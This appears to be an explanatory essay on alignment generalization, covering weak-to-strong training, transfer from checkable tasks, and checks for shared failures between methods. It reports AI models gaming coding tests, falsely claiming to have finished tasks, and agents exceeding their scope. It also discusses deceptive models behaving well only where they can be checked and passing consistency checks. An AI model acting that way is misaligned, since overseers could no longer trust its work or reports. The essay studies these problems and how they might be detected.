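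In an appendix to their 2023 paper, Burns and colleagues describe a larger plan that includes weak-to-strong generalization. Developers would align the first model capable of automating alignment research, validate it with the best available tests, and have it work out how to align much more capable systems. The plan depends on models having no hidden long-term goals after pretraining, AI capabilities growing gradually enough, and moderately superhuman models being able to solve the remaining problems. Burns and colleagues warn that people often do not make clear which problems their plans are meant to solve and which they assume will not be obstacles.

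The assumption that the desired concept is natural to the model requires that the concept be easy to elicit and that it extend to cases beyond human understanding in a way people would endorse if they understood everything the model does. "What a careful expert would say" could be easy to elicit but fail to extend in this way.

A plan based on easy questions needs the same assumption. In a 2025 list of research directions, Anthropic suggests that easy-to-hard generalization may be especially useful when labels on hard tasks are systematically wrong. But in the earlier Bayesian calculation, correct labels on easy questions lead the student to the right answer only if it initially favours the truth, so easy-to-hard training is only a partial backup for weak-to-strong training.

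### What laboratories expect from checkable tasks

AI companies also train models on tasks with automatic checks, such as mathematics and programming, and expect some of the skills to carry over to tasks without such checks. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that this training had started with mathematics competitions and was expanding to programming and many other tasks, with generalization as the goal.

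Amodei said Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't". He is almost certain this path will work, and his remaining doubt is about tasks that are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars or making a fundamental scientific discovery. His claim is mainly about ability, and a model could become good at such tasks and still tell people what they expect to hear about the results.

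OpenAI researchers report a similar result for behaviour in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026). They rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and scores improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some outside the training domains. The gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is evidence of transfer between domains, but weaker evidence of transfer to situations that nobody can judge, because a benchmark needs some way to score the answers.

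OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, is more cautious. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment and says there is no satisfactory theory of it. He describes two main approaches to alignment training. One is to reward aligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, which he considers brittle in situations that training did not cover. The other is to build on what models learned from pretraining text, but he thinks this approach is vulnerable to further training on very hard goals. Both depend on generalization, so using them together may provide less redundancy than it seems.

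Pachocki gives an example of incomplete generalization. When OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they followed a rule against manipulating people. But they took other actions outside their assigned scope that violated the spirit of values they had learned elsewhere.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) questions whether success on checkable tasks will extend to tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong. Some people cite writing as an uncheckable task that models do well. The paper replies that people can judge writing reliably even if they can't state exact criteria, so developers can reward good writing directly.

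Training on a checkable substitute can carry the substitute's errors over to the real task. Suppose developers want a model to design experiments that reveal whether another model is honest. They can't easily score such designs, so they train the model to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty reliably, the model learns to predict flawed results. The developers then face both problems, because the training task is easier than the real one and its labels contain systematic errors.

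An automatic check can have systematic errors too. A program may pass every test without doing what its user wanted, so a model may learn to pass tests instead of writing correct code, just as it may learn human opinion instead of truth from human judgments. *Alignment is not solved* (2026) notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, often manipulated test cases. Bowkis and colleagues cite more recent results from impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks give models an unusually strong incentive to cheat, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many current errors are still fairly easy to catch.

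### How much agreement between methods is worth

When nobody can check the answers, a developer may train one model with each method and compare them. Suppose again that each method has a 20% risk of failure. On a yes-or-no question where the human verdict is wrong, assume that a method that works gives the right answer and one that fails gives the wrong answer. A single model is then right with probability 80%. The table shows how much agreement adds:

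| | Models disagree | Probability that an agreed answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 32% | 94% |
| Shared cause with probability 0.10 | 18% | 86% |
| Fully shared cause | 0% | 80% |

Agreement between the two models is no evidence that they are right if they always fail together, but it is useful if they fail independently. A team that sees few disagreements can't tell whether both methods worked or both models learned the same wrong concept. Disagreement is more informative because it proves that at least one model is wrong, so the mathematicians could spend their limited checking time on the proofs where the models disagree.

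Leike proposes many such comparisons, checking a model's answers against its own explanations, its answers to reworded questions, the answers of copies trained by weak-to-strong methods, and what researchers know about its internal workings. He concludes that a model that passes every check is either truthful or "an incredibly consistent liar", and hopes that enough checks will make consistent lying too hard for even the best models. These checks work less well against a human simulator, which can copy people's fairly consistent beliefs instead of inventing lies.

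The same problem affects larger collections of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten research papers that each suggest a new AI system is not secretly pursuing its own goals. If all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how AI agents behave, a reader who treats them as independent would greatly underestimate the risk. AI systems that write such papers may share training data and weights, and the human reviewers share biases. Selecting a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but people would then have to trust whoever selected them.

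### Checks that could reveal a shared failure

A better check uses questions where the truth and the suspected rival concept give different answers. Most questions don't meet this condition. If the mathematicians would misjudge 2% of long proofs, a random sample of 100 contains two useful proofs on average and has a 13% chance of containing none. A model that always predicts their verdict would score about 98%.

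Hard questions whose answers become known later are one source. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. The mathematicians could ask the model about proofs that specialists are still reviewing and wait for the outcome, which may take years. They could avoid the wait by testing an older model, because more problems have been solved since its training data ended, but its salient concepts may differ from those of the model they plan to use.

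Problems that people solve within a few years may also be easier than the ones for which developers most need AI. And if the solution is what experts expected, it can't be used to distinguish truth from expert opinion. Bowkis and colleagues mention a case where the two differed. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed, wrongly, that light travels through a medium called the aether. Questions with such surprising answers are valuable tests, but they are rare.

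Developers can get results sooner with questions that people are known to answer wrongly. If a truthful model gets 90% of these right and a human simulator gets 10%, three correct answers favour the truthful model by 729 to 1 (9³), provided the questions are independent. Bowkis and colleagues also propose tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't. The mathematicians could train a model on students' verdicts and test it on proofs whose flaws students usually miss. The main drawback is the amount of expert time this takes.

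This check can't rule out a model that predicts experts' answers instead of students', especially if the experts' answers are in its training text. It also covers only the rival concepts someone thought to test. Canavan and colleagues found that cues such as a professor's opinion can mislead elicitation methods, and they recommended including such challenges in evaluations. But they warned that even a method that passes could run into unforeseen problems on real tasks.

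Better labels are a third kind of evidence, because their correctness doesn't depend on which concept the student initially prefers. The mathematicians could check a random sample of long proofs in full. If the model judged all 50 proofs in a sample correctly, they could be 95% confident that its error rate was below about 6%. To lower that limit to 1%, they would need about 300 proofs, which would take one person almost six years at a week per proof.

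AI assistance could lower the cost of improving the labels, but the labels would then depend on the assistant. If the assistant is a copy of the student, it may overlook the same flaws, and the labels will agree with the student even where the student is wrong. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 report from Google DeepMind, developers need good reasons to believe that assisted oversight will extend correctly to situations people can't understand directly. Tests for this are hard to design because nobody knows how large the gap between people and future AI systems will be.

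Ansh suggests running tests in fields that are hard but checkable, such as cryptography, using the same AI systems developers plan to deploy, so that they don't have to extrapolate from weaker models. However, an AI system could probably tell these fields apart from the ones developers care about. If it were trying to deceive them, it could behave well only where they can check its work. Developers could prepare for this by having a separate team build models that try to defeat a method. Ansh thinks this test is probably too strict for many weak-to-strong methods, since the team may be able to manipulate a model's internals in ways a real deceptive model could not.

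All these checks rely on questions that somebody can eventually answer. That may never be possible for one use that Canavan and colleagues describe, detecting AI systems that break the law in ways people would not notice. Without true labels for such cases, a failed method may look the same as a working one until it causes serious harm. A backup offers little protection here, because the developer has no reason to switch to it.
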